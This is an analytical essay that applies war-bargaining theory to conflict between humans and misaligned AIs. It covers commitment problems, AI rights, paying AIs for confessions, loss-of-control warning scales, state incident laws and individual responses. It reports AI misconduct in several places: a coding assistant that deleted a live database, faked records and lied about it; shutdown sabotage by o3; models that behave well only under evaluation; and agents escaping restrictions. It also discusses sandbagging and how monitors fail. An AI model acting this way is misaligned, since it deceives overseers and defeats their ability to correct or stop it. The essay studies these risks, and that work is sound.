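Peace is better than war for both sides in both rows, but the change from one row to the other can cause a war. Suppose the two sides agree today that the AIs will get 20 units. Once the AIs have an 80% chance of winning, they can threaten a war worth 70 units to them, so they have no reason to settle for 20. Humans who see this coming expect to end up with only 10 to 30 units, and would rather fight now for an expected 70. This is a commitment problem, because the two sides can't trust each other to keep a deal once their relative power changes.

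### Why generosity may not be enough

Humans may attack even if the AIs try to prevent it by giving them more at the start. Suppose there are 100 units to divide in each of two years, and the AIs' chance of winning a war rises from 20% in the first year to 80% in the second. Each side loses 10 units by fighting, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps everything in both years. Attacking at once is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units to humans. If the AIs instead hand over all 100 units in the first year, humans can expect at most 30 in the second, because the AIs could get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting. Humans would then have at most 130 units in total, which is less than 150, so they attack.

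Both sides would do better if the AIs could make a binding promise to give humans 80 units a year. Humans would get 160 in total and the AIs 40, while a war in the first year is worth only 30 to the AIs. But no court or police force could hold the AIs to the promise.

This can happen even if neither side is malicious or misinformed. In Fearon's account, the weakening side attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. He gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army, though he thinks this fear made war more likely only in combination with other causes.

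The speed of the change matters a great deal. For a conflict that continues year after year, Fearon shows that the weakening side gains by attacking if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning this year and from next year on, c is the weakening side's losses from war as a fraction of one year's resources, and δ is how much next year counts relative to this one. For example, with δ = 0.9 and human losses equal to a full year's resources (c = 1), the AIs might have a 20% chance of winning now. Humans would then gain by attacking if they expect that chance to exceed about 23% next year.

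Applying the same test every year gives a more hopeful result for slow changes. With these values, the AIs' chance of winning could rise from 20% to 80% over 11 years in steps small enough that humans would never gain by attacking, whereas a jump to 80% within one year would start a war. Goldstein worries about such jumps because AI systems sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly and might learn to improve themselves. But even after a peaceful rise, the AIs could demand 90% of the resources, and humans would do no better by fighting.

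Some deals are unstable because they would shift the balance of power. If an AI agreed to let people install an off switch, it would be weaker the next time the two sides disagreed, and people could use the switch to demand more. If people allowed an AI to improve itself a little, they would face a stronger opponent afterwards. Fearon describes the same problem in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands. The Finns believed Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war.

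### When the two sides disagree about their strength

A commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides agree on who would probably win. If they disagree, there may be no deal that both would accept in the first place. Suppose war would do 10 units of damage to each side, and humans put the AIs' chance of winning at 20% while the AIs put it at 60%. Humans would offer at most 30 units, and the AIs would demand at least 50. With this much damage, no deal is possible if the AIs' estimate of their own chances is more than 20 percentage points higher than the humans' estimate.

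Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind to be common. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so neither side has a past one to learn from. A score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting how an AI would do in a fight. Many people might also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, so they would put humans' chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

Telling the other side the truth may not work. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon points out that Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. An AI that had found a flaw in an army's communications network would face the same problem. It could prove its strength only by showing people the flaw, which they would then repair.

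### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause, missing focal points, affects how a war spreads more than how it begins. A focal point is an obvious place to stop, such as a river, a national border or the first use of nuclear weapons. Enemies can respect one without discussing it, because each expects the other to notice it too.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If one side fights a total war and the other a limited one, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to fight a limited war too.

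AIs and people might struggle to form that expectation. Human armies have some reason to spare enemy civilians because they have civilians of their own to protect, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or farmland. Biological weapons would harm people but not AIs, and even an attack on the AIs could kill large numbers of people because many data centres are in or near cities.

This seems the weakest of the three causes. Fearon, writing about surprise attacks, doubts that a few rational parties who could talk to each other would fail to solve this kind of problem. AIs already speak human languages fluently, so the two sides could at least discuss where to stop. They might still find it hard to think of a limit that required similar sacrifices from both.

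### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement, Goldstein proposes better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He also suggests designing AIs to analyse evidence roughly as people do. But a misaligned AI could deliberately do badly on the tests. Even accurate tests would not solve the commitment problem, and they might make it worse by showing people how fast they were losing ground.

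Limits on capability growth, including a ban on AIs improving AIs, address the commitment problem directly. If the AIs' chance of winning stayed at 20%, a 20-unit share would remain acceptable to both sides. As with any pause in AI development, the main objection is that a company or country that secretly broke the limit would gain an advantage. The AIs might also object, though Fearon argues that a rising power may choose to limit its own strength to avoid being attacked. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason.

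Goldstein would create focal points by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any conflict could centre on its borders. He also mentions "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which would match each human city with a computing cluster that the AIs would lose if they attacked that city. The threat would do little to deter AIs that kept copies of themselves elsewhere. A territory with its own factories and power stations would also make the AIs stronger, which would bring back the commitment problem.

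He also suggests making it harder for AIs to act together, by building them to different designs or tying each one to a particular country. This could prevent a joint attack, but it would also make bargaining harder, because people would have to negotiate with many separate groups of AIs, none of which could promise that the others would keep the peace.

### Trade and political rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops the proposal to make peace more valuable. Under present law, companies own their AIs and have strong reason to shut down or retrain one that shares only some of their goals. The AI has just as much reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained. A right not to be shut down would also help little, since people could revoke it whenever it became inconvenient. The two sides couldn't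 rely on a court to enforce a single, comprehensive peace treaty either, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue.

They propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then sell people a cancer treatment in exchange for computing time. Each contract would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce, and together the contracts would give both sides a growing reason to avoid war.

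In the two-year example, suppose trade is worth an extra 30 units a year to humans for as long as peace lasts. If the AIs give humans all 100 units in the first year, humans get 130. Even if the AIs take all 100 in the second year, humans still get 30 from trade. Their total is 160, more than the 150 they could expect from attacking immediately.

However, this works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even an AI that was better at everything might pay people to do simpler work so that it could concentrate on what it did best. But if AIs could cheaply make more copies to do the simpler work too, they would have little reason to hire people, and human bargaining power would shrink as it does in a slow rivalry. Much stronger AIs could also dictate the prices. Salib and Goldstein themselves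 say these rights are not a panacea.

A bargain could go further by giving AIs political rights. Democracies have almost never fought one another, so Goldstein suggests that AIs could become citizens of existing democracies or form a democratic state of their own. An AI that could vote, campaign and hold office might have less need to use force, because it could pursue its goals by persuasion.

The most obvious problem with letting AIs vote is that they can be copied. A party of AIs could make 100 million copies before an election and outvote everyone else. Giving one vote to each model instead of each copy would prevent this, but developers could then train many slightly different models. It is also unclear whether peace between democracies would extend to AIs. One common explanation for that peace is that voters don't want to die or lose their children in a war, and an AI with backups might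 not share that fear. Political rights would also give AIs a lasting share of control, so a country that granted those rights to misaligned AIs would be accepting a partial win in the hope of avoiding something worse.

### Where the model stops being useful

Goldstein limits his argument to a broad middle range of AI power. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain. He compares the stronger AIs to people stepping on ant-hills, who lose so little by doing it that the ants have nothing to negotiate with.

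Suppose the AIs' chance of winning a war rose to 99% and the fighting itself did them almost no harm. They would then accept no less than about 99 of the 100 units. A peaceful division would still be possible in theory, but humans would get at most about one unit. That could be plenty if the two sides were dividing a galaxy, but 1% of Earth would not be enough for everyone alive today. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would fill about 4% of the world's land, not counting farmland.

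Any lasting deal would therefore have to start while people could still seriously harm the AIs' interests, and it would have to remain worthwhile for the AIs once people lost that power. Neither trade nor political rights can guarantee that it would.

### Paying a misaligned AI

Smaller deals might reduce the risk of takeover without giving AIs lasting control of anything. For example, a developer could offer a misaligned AI money or computing time if it revealed how it had sabotaged safety research. The most promising candidate would be an AI that thought it was too weak to take over and expected to be replaced soon by a newer model with different goals. Staying silent might help only the newer model.

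The price would depend heavily on the AI's attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it valued every unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. The paper recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. One possible formula for how much an AI values having w dollars is

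u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

With this formula, even unlimited wealth is worth only 1, so a 50% chance of taking over is worth 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It will cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which happens once x reaches about 394. Spread over time, that is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day.

The result depends heavily on how much the AI trusts that it will be paid. If it thought there was only a 49% chance of payment, no sum would be large enough, because even unlimited wealth would have an expected value of only 0.49. The AI must consider payment more likely than a successful takeover, so this approach fails with an AI that is almost certain to win. The paper expresses the hope that weaker AIs would accept such deals and help align stronger ones before they arrived.

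Nobody yet knows how reliably developers could train this attitude into an AI. An overly cautious AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning much more with less certainty. Outsiders could also try to bribe an AI, but it would accept only if it trusted them more than its developer. Paying AIs might help them rebel, but 10 cents a day would add little to the power of an AI that already helped run a company.

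In one real deal, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of lying about them, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objections to Fish. The experiment shows that an offer can make a model more open about its objections. It is weak evidence about an AI planning a takeover, which would have far more to hide.

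### Why deals with AIs could fall through

Distrust on both sides can prevent a deal that would benefit both. Suppose an AI would do safety research for 40 units and people value the work at 100. If each side thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will keep its word, the AI will ask for at least 50 units and people will offer up to 80, so they can agree. If each thinks the chance is 50%, the AI will ask for at least 80 and people will offer no more than 50, so they can't agree.

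AIs have good reason to distrust offers from humans, because researchers often put them in invented situations to see how they behave. An AI that received a real offer might take it for another test. Transformer describes a proposal for AI companies to adopt honesty policies, under which staff would mark genuine offers with a special tag and compensate AIs they had deceived in safety tests. AIs could trust the tag only if nobody ever misused it. A company that stopped deceiving its AIs entirely could no longer run many of its current tests.

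An AI also has no legal standing to enforce a deal, so it could not sue a company that put money in an account for it and later took the money back. A charitable trust could hold the money and sue on the AI's behalf without a new law. But no company can promise what a future government will do, and a frightened public might demand that the government confiscate an AI's property. Small payments that an AI can spend immediately avoid much of this problem.

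People, in turn, have to check whether the AI keeps its side of the bargain. If an AI points out a hidden flaw it left in a program, engineers can confirm this within hours. If it promises to do its best on alignment research, they might not know for years whether it kept its word. A promise never to attempt a takeover is the hardest to check, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would behave the same way as one that had given up.

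Unstable goals make long deals even harder. A model may act as if it wants different things in different conversations, and later training may change its goals. It is also unclear whether an agreement with one copy would bind the others. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AIs only need to act as if they can make deals, whether or not they have any inner experience. That may be enough for a deal to obtain evidence in a single conversation, but a promise to keep the peace would require almost every copy to behave consistently for years.

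Payments for confessions could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to uncover. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme more and save the evidence to sell. A developer could reduce this risk by paying only for evidence of scheming that happened before the offer, as long as it could establish when the scheming happened. Salib notes that an AI that admits to being misaligned also gives its developer a reason to retrain it or take it out of use. The payment would have to make up for that loss too.

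For now, the most practical deals are therefore quick ones that reward an AI for evidence people can check. A developer could learn from them that a model is dangerous, but they would do little to settle how humans and AIs should share power.

### What Native Americans kept

If AIs became far stronger than people, humans might end up in a position like that of Native Americans in the United States today. Native Americans lost a long struggle for the continent and are poorer than the average American, but tribes still hold land and govern some of their own affairs, and their members have the same legal protections as other citizens. Similarly, AIs with many different goals might own most of the economy but find it useful to keep a legal system that also protected people.

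The tribes still have land partly because many other Americans came to believe that taking the rest would be wrong. AIs might have no such scruples. Training might make some of them care about people a little, but a misaligned AI could easily care about something else entirely.

Taking the remaining land by force might also lead to greater losses than the land is worth. People could protect themselves in the same way for a while, since they could damage power lines, factories and data centres. But this protection would weaken as AIs took over armies and industry, until they reached the point that Goldstein illustrates with the ant-hills.

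Tribes also benefit from the self-interest of other minorities, who might oppose the government taking away tribes' rights for fear of losing their own next. AIs would protect people for this reason only if they worried about losing their own rights, which is possible in a world with many kinds of AI. But a handful of companies train the leading models, and all copies of a model may have much the same goals. The AIs could also agree on a rule that removed only humans' rights, which would threaten none of them.

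In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave an arrangement of this kind only about a 5% chance of working. His guess was about one particular future and is more than three years old, so it is not a current estimate of how likely partial wins are in general.

The comparison also leaves out how much Native Americans lost before they reached their present position. War, disease and forced removal killed a large part of the population, and the United States broke many of the treaties it had signed. In 1868 it promised the Black Hills to the Sioux, but it took the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. More than a century later, in 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation, but the land was not returned. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. The commitment problem would predict this failure, since the stronger side broke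 the treaty once the land became valuable and the weaker side could not punish it for doing so.

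## Telling the scenarios apart and choosing when unsure

In 2026 AI progress sped up, companies handed more work to AI, and AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These events would fit a slow rivalry, the run-up to a fast takeover or the start of a partial win, so people have to choose their responses before they know which scenario they face. Some signs point more towards one scenario than another, but people relying on any one of them can miss something important.

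| Scenario | What to watch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rivalry | How often people override AI recommendations | Staff who approve everything because they have stopped checking |
| Slow rivalry | Which actions AI may take without approval | Decisions that people still sign but no longer make |
| Fast takeover | Pace of progress, including unreleased models | A jump in one dangerous skill, such as hacking |
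| Fast takeover | Share of AI research that AI does | Whether anyone understands the results |
| Partial win | How long AIs keep running outside authorised limits | Dormant copies |
| Partial win | Whether separate AIs work together | Copies that make the same choice without communicating |

### Pace and automated research

A speedup in AI progress doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a broad index of AI abilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when models that reason at length before answering arrived. A warning system based only on speed would have triggered then, when AI still did little of the research.

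Outsiders can also miss a real acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. The recent speed-up becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes a measure that every company could publish, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's models went from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and the newest are below 0.8. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only the first phase of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with similar scores, so anyone watching perplexity alone would have thought that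 progress had nearly stopped, even though OpenAI's models had learned to reason in that time.

Figures on automated research are just as easy to misread. By August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of research for every human workday. But in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

The danger of automated research depends partly on how well people oversee it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more than they can check while they forget how the code works. The paper proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how often AIs try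 to subvert the research, and which actions AIs may take without approval. These measures work best in combination. For example, heavier use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI's work were also increasing.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received only the 50 or so most serious.

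If a company's monitor rarely blocks its AI agents' actions, the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing a lot. The company can test the monitor by telling an AI to sabotage an experiment and seeing whether the monitor catches it, but this doesn't show how often AIs would attempt sabotage on their own.

None of these figures shows whether staff understand what their agents have built. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. In one fictional example, a team whose code has passed every review tells the auditors that the code ignores unfinished experiments. It actually fills in their missing scores with the median, so an unfinished experiment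 could rank first.

Bodkin and colleagues also find that in leading open-source AI projects, people now write fewer review comments per line of code as the amount of code grows. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though a short review can still be good.

### A warning scale for loss of control

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Its seven indicators of loss of control are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only looked right in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. A scale then turns sightings of these into warning levels:

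| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Failing controls and harm on a large scale |

The Institute takes no position on the current level, which would be hard to assign using its criteria. For example, in 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. As an isolated incident, this suggests Level 2. But the Institute connects this kind of behaviour with deception, self-preservation and scheming, and three indicators in a single case is one criterion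 for Level 4.

The scale is better suited to a fast takeover or a partial win than to a slow rivalry, because its indicators mostly detect misbehaviour. A country could in principle hand nearly all its decisions to obedient AIs and still be at Level 0. To detect this, officials would need data on who actually makes decisions, such as who belongs to the decisive coalitions in Moon and Boudreaux's model.

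A response tied to a high level might also come too late. The Institute warns that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, that they can act faster than people respond, and that control could fail in ways nobody has thought of. Governments would therefore do better to tie some responses to Levels 2 and 3, even though this would mean more false alarms.

### Why reassuring signs can mislead

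A slow rivalry can look exactly like preparation for a seizure of power. If an army hands its supply planning and then its targeting to an AI, commanders will see the same good results whether the AI is loyal or is waiting until it controls enough weapons. A yearly exercise without the AI would show whether the army could still function if the AI turned against it, though it would not reveal the AI's intentions.

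People can also mistake a contained incident for a solved problem. Suppose agents break out of a company's test systems about once a month, at random times. The company repairs the flaw, and the next month passes without a breakout. Even if the repair did nothing, there was a 37% chance of that happening. The chance of going three months without a breakout would be only 5%, but by then the company may be testing a different model.

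A fix can also work only partly. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common, but some models still sabotaged their shutdown.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment in a capable model, because a misaligned one has reason to look harmless. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model always passes a safety test. If a misaligned model would fail 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If it usually recognises the test and would fail only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.5%. The Institute cites experiments in which models behaved well during explicit evaluations but changed their approach when monitoring seemed to relax. It therefore recommends continuous monitoring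 after release, though a model could learn to recognise that too.

### What the state laws would reveal

Three American states have passed laws that should reveal some incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a general 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

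The New York law covers cases where a model subverts its developer's controls or monitoring, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. It also covers loss of control that injures or kills someone. IRMI notes that reports must state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

The 72 hours begin only when the developer determines that an incident has happened, so a developer that investigates slowly can report late, and one that doesn't notice an incident doesn't have to report it. One of Anthropic's 2026 incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. New York's final text also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

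Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors might find incidents that a company overlooked or kept quiet. But a company could train and replace several models between audits.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York now defines a large developer by its revenue instead of its computing power, so a company with a powerful model and few customers might escape the stricter duties. Developers also can't see everything their customers do. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session of an agent's work. Agents that worked together through separate accounts could therefore look like unrelated customers.

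These laws would reveal very little about a slow rivalry. They apply to companies that develop AI, but the loss of influence happens in the banks, employers and ministries that use it, usually without an incident to report.

### Responses compared

When the signs are this ambiguous, it makes sense to test each response against several possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* provides five scenarios for such tests, varying in how fast AI improves and how many actors control it. The table below tests each response in the same way against slow rivalry, fast takeover and partial wins. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that each response is in place in time.

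| Response | Slow rivalry | Fast takeover | Partial win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax or limit automation | Useful: makes replacing people less profitable | Of little use: affects employers more than AI research | Useful: leaves fewer systems for an AI to hold |
| Give citizens shares in AI companies | Useful: protects incomes and some influence | Of little use: shares are worthless after a seizure | Potentially harmful: owners may oppose shutting down a profitable AI |
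| Put inspectors inside AI companies | Of little use: every system may be working as intended | Useful: could expose hidden agents early | Useful: helps trace what an AI holds |
| Slow frontier AI | Of little use alone: existing AI can still replace people | Useful: allows time for tests and defences | Useful: makes sudden shifts in power less likely |
| Let AI run cyber-defences | Potentially harmful: increases dependence | Useful if the AI is loyal: it can match an attacker's speed | Useful if the AI is loyal: it can find copies |
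| Give AIs property and contract rights | Potentially harmful: AIs can compete with people for assets | Of little use: a far stronger AI need not trade | Useful: gives both sides a reason to keep the peace |
| Keep people in command of armies and police | Useful: they can refuse orders | Useful: leaves no automated army to capture | Useful: makes it harder for an AI to defend what it holds |
| Keep manual controls and spare equipment | Useful: services can run without AI | Useful: limits what an AI can seize remotely | Useful: makes removing an AI cheaper |
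| Test whether staff understand AI's work | Useful: preserves skills | Useful: makes sabotage easier to spot | Useful: people can take over from an AI |

Only the last three help in every scenario, because they preserve people's ability to act without AI. That ability is valuable whatever the AI wants and however fast it improves. Manual controls are probably the easiest of the three to keep. Human command of armies is the hardest because of military competition, and keeping it would probably require an international agreement.

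A response that helps in only one scenario can still be the better choice. Suppose a government can afford either secure laboratories, which would prevent 60 units of harm in a fast takeover and none otherwise, or manual controls, which would prevent 20 units in any of the three scenarios. If only one scenario can happen, the laboratories are better when a fast takeover makes up more than a third of the three scenarios' combined probability. A government that has no idea which scenario is most likely would have little reason to prefer either, and might reasonably divide its money between them.

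### When responses conflict

Slowing frontier AI could prolong a slow rivalry and perhaps make it more intense. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on August 7, the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. All of that stayed in research, but a company under a national limit might use its spare chips to sell more of its existing AI. Employers would then automate faster even though the strongest models had stopped improving.

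A limit could therefore include a rule on how the company uses the computing power it frees. In one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety, Mint reports. If a slowdown freed a tenth of the rest and the company had to spend it on safety, that share would rise to about 15%. Safety research might not speed up as much, because some of it depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

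Using AI for defence makes people more dependent on it. People could never check everything that Anthropic's 30,000 agents do, so the company has to trust its automated monitors or run far fewer agents. Removing the monitors while the agents kept working would make matters worse. Defenders can limit the dependence by staying able to work without the AI. A hospital, for example, could let AI look for intruders in its network but practise working from paper records several times a year.

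The property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose could help prevent a war but also speed up displacement. An AI with those rights could start companies, keep the profits and buy land just as people's work was losing its value. A government could begin with narrower rights, such as payment in computing time, and forbid AIs to own land or companies, but the AIs would then have less to lose by fighting.

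### Whether slower progress is safer

AI leaders and politicians disagree about whether to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, and President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace themselves. More than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to find ways to manage the speed of AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

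The main argument for going slowly is that it gives people more warning. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, engineers can study a dangerous tendency before it becomes catastrophic. Outsiders, including legislatures, also have more time to notice a reckless project and intervene.

The main argument against this is that people get used to small risks. Each step that causes no disaster makes the next one look safe, and meanwhile hospitals and banks come to depend on AI too heavily to give it up. There may also be no obvious moment to stop when a company releases a slightly better model every two months. Physicists knew exactly when the danger from the first nuclear test would begin, so they calculated beforehand whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

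Many small steps are not automatically safer than one big one. Suppose AI goes through 50 small steps, the first of which has a 1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk depends on what happens to the risk along the way:

| Risk at each later step | Total risk over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 39% |
| Falls by a twentieth each time, as people learn | 17% |
| Rises by a fiftieth each time, as people grow careless | 57% |

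If a single leap carried a 30% risk, small steps would be safer only if people learned from them.

Companies could partly measure whether people would learn. They could check whether a repair that worked on one model also works on the next, since lessons from weak systems help little if they don't carry over to strong ones. They could also compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other research. Chan and colleagues recommend this comparison in their paper on measurement, and raise the possibility that safety research will gain less because its results are harder to measure. In that case, slower progress would help only if companies put more people and computing power into safety.

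It is unclear whether governments and companies would use the extra time a slowdown gives them. The record from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but a month later another OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions. A slower pace is probably safer if the same kinds of incident stop happening and essential services can still run without AI. If incidents keep repeating and each yearly exercise without AI goes worse than the last, a slowdown would mostly give people more time to become dependent on AI.

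## What individuals can do, and when

People who want to influence how AI turns out may have less time than a forecast of the takeover date suggests. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that they should plan around the point of no return, the day they lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk. That day could come years before AIs hold any political power.

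He gives three examples. In the first, a developer still has a superhuman AI locked up, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon release their own. The conquest could take years, but by then nobody could prevent it. In the second, weaker AIs earn so much money that there is too much political opposition to keep them out of powerful positions. In the third, AI persuasion tools make politics so tribal that no government takes the risk seriously, even though AI is not yet good at much else. The persuasion experiments of 2026 suggest this last danger is still some way off.

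The date when a person's influence runs out depends on what that person can do. A legislator who can help pass an emergency law in six weeks may still have influence when a student two years from graduating has none left. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might decline over several years, and that this may already have begun.

### A rule for timing

A simple way to compare plans is to multiply each plan's effect by the chance that it finishes before the point of no return. If that point comes in 2030 and the takeover in 2035, a degree finished in 2031 is a year late, even though nothing visible has happened by then.

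As an invented example, someone who wants to work on AI safety can take a four-year degree or move into a useful job within six months. The degree has an effect of 10 and a 40% chance of finishing in time, so it scores 4.0. The job has an effect of only 5 but a 90% chance, so it scores 4.5 and is the better choice. These chances roughly fit a window for action that has a 20% chance of closing each year. Changing that figure changes the scores:

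| Chance each year that the window closes | Four-year degree | Six-month move |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| About 20% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 4.9 |

The two plans tie at about 18% a year, so anyone who expects a longer window should take the degree.

Published estimates fall on both sides of that line. If Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year applied every year, it would favour the job by about 4 to 2. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten, or roughly 7–9% a year. If the window closed only when AI was doing half of knowledge-work jobs, this would favour the degree by about 7 to 5. Neither estimate is about the point of no return, which could come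 before either event.

The rule leaves out anything a plan achieves along the way. A student can do research or campaign before graduating, and a degree may still be useful in a slow rivalry even when it comes too late to help prevent one. But someone who takes the job can go back to university if progress is slower than expected, while a student can't recover the years spent studying if progress is faster. This favours the job when the scores are close.

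### Four positions at four stages

The actions a person can finish in time also depend on their position. In the table below, "rapid automation" means the stage at which AI does most AI research, and a "warning shot" is a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. The stages may come in a different order. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot that happened while people still did much of the research.

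| Position | Before rapid automation | During rapid automation | After a warning shot | After a partial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Build tests and halt procedures; learn what the law protects | Refuse to drop checks on AI's work; report a hidden speed-up | Preserve records and tell investigators what happened | Help find copies and rebuild systems people can trust |
| Public officials | Pass emergency powers and hire technical staff | Use those powers and inspect companies | Push bills that are already drafted; question executives | Decide about a shutdown before removal costs more |
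| Voters and organisers | Build groups and agree on demands | Press officials to use the limits they have | Ask legislators to back a particular bill | Support removing the AI even if services suffer |
| People with no special access | Save, keep up skills and store supplies | Practise working without AI; join a group | Update supplies and records; contact a representative | Follow instructions they can verify; report suspicious job offers |

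An AI that controls only part of the world still needs people to do physical work, so some job offers may come from it. Someone paid well by an employer they have never met to plug in equipment at a data centre may be working for the AI, and could report the job.

### Staff at AI companies

Staff at AI companies are often the first to see a danger, and for now they have influence because their employers need them. That influence will shrink as AI takes over the research. If AI did nine tenths of the work, a company could lose many of its researchers and barely slow down.

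Speaking out can be expensive. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts and the risks these employees feared weren't illegal.

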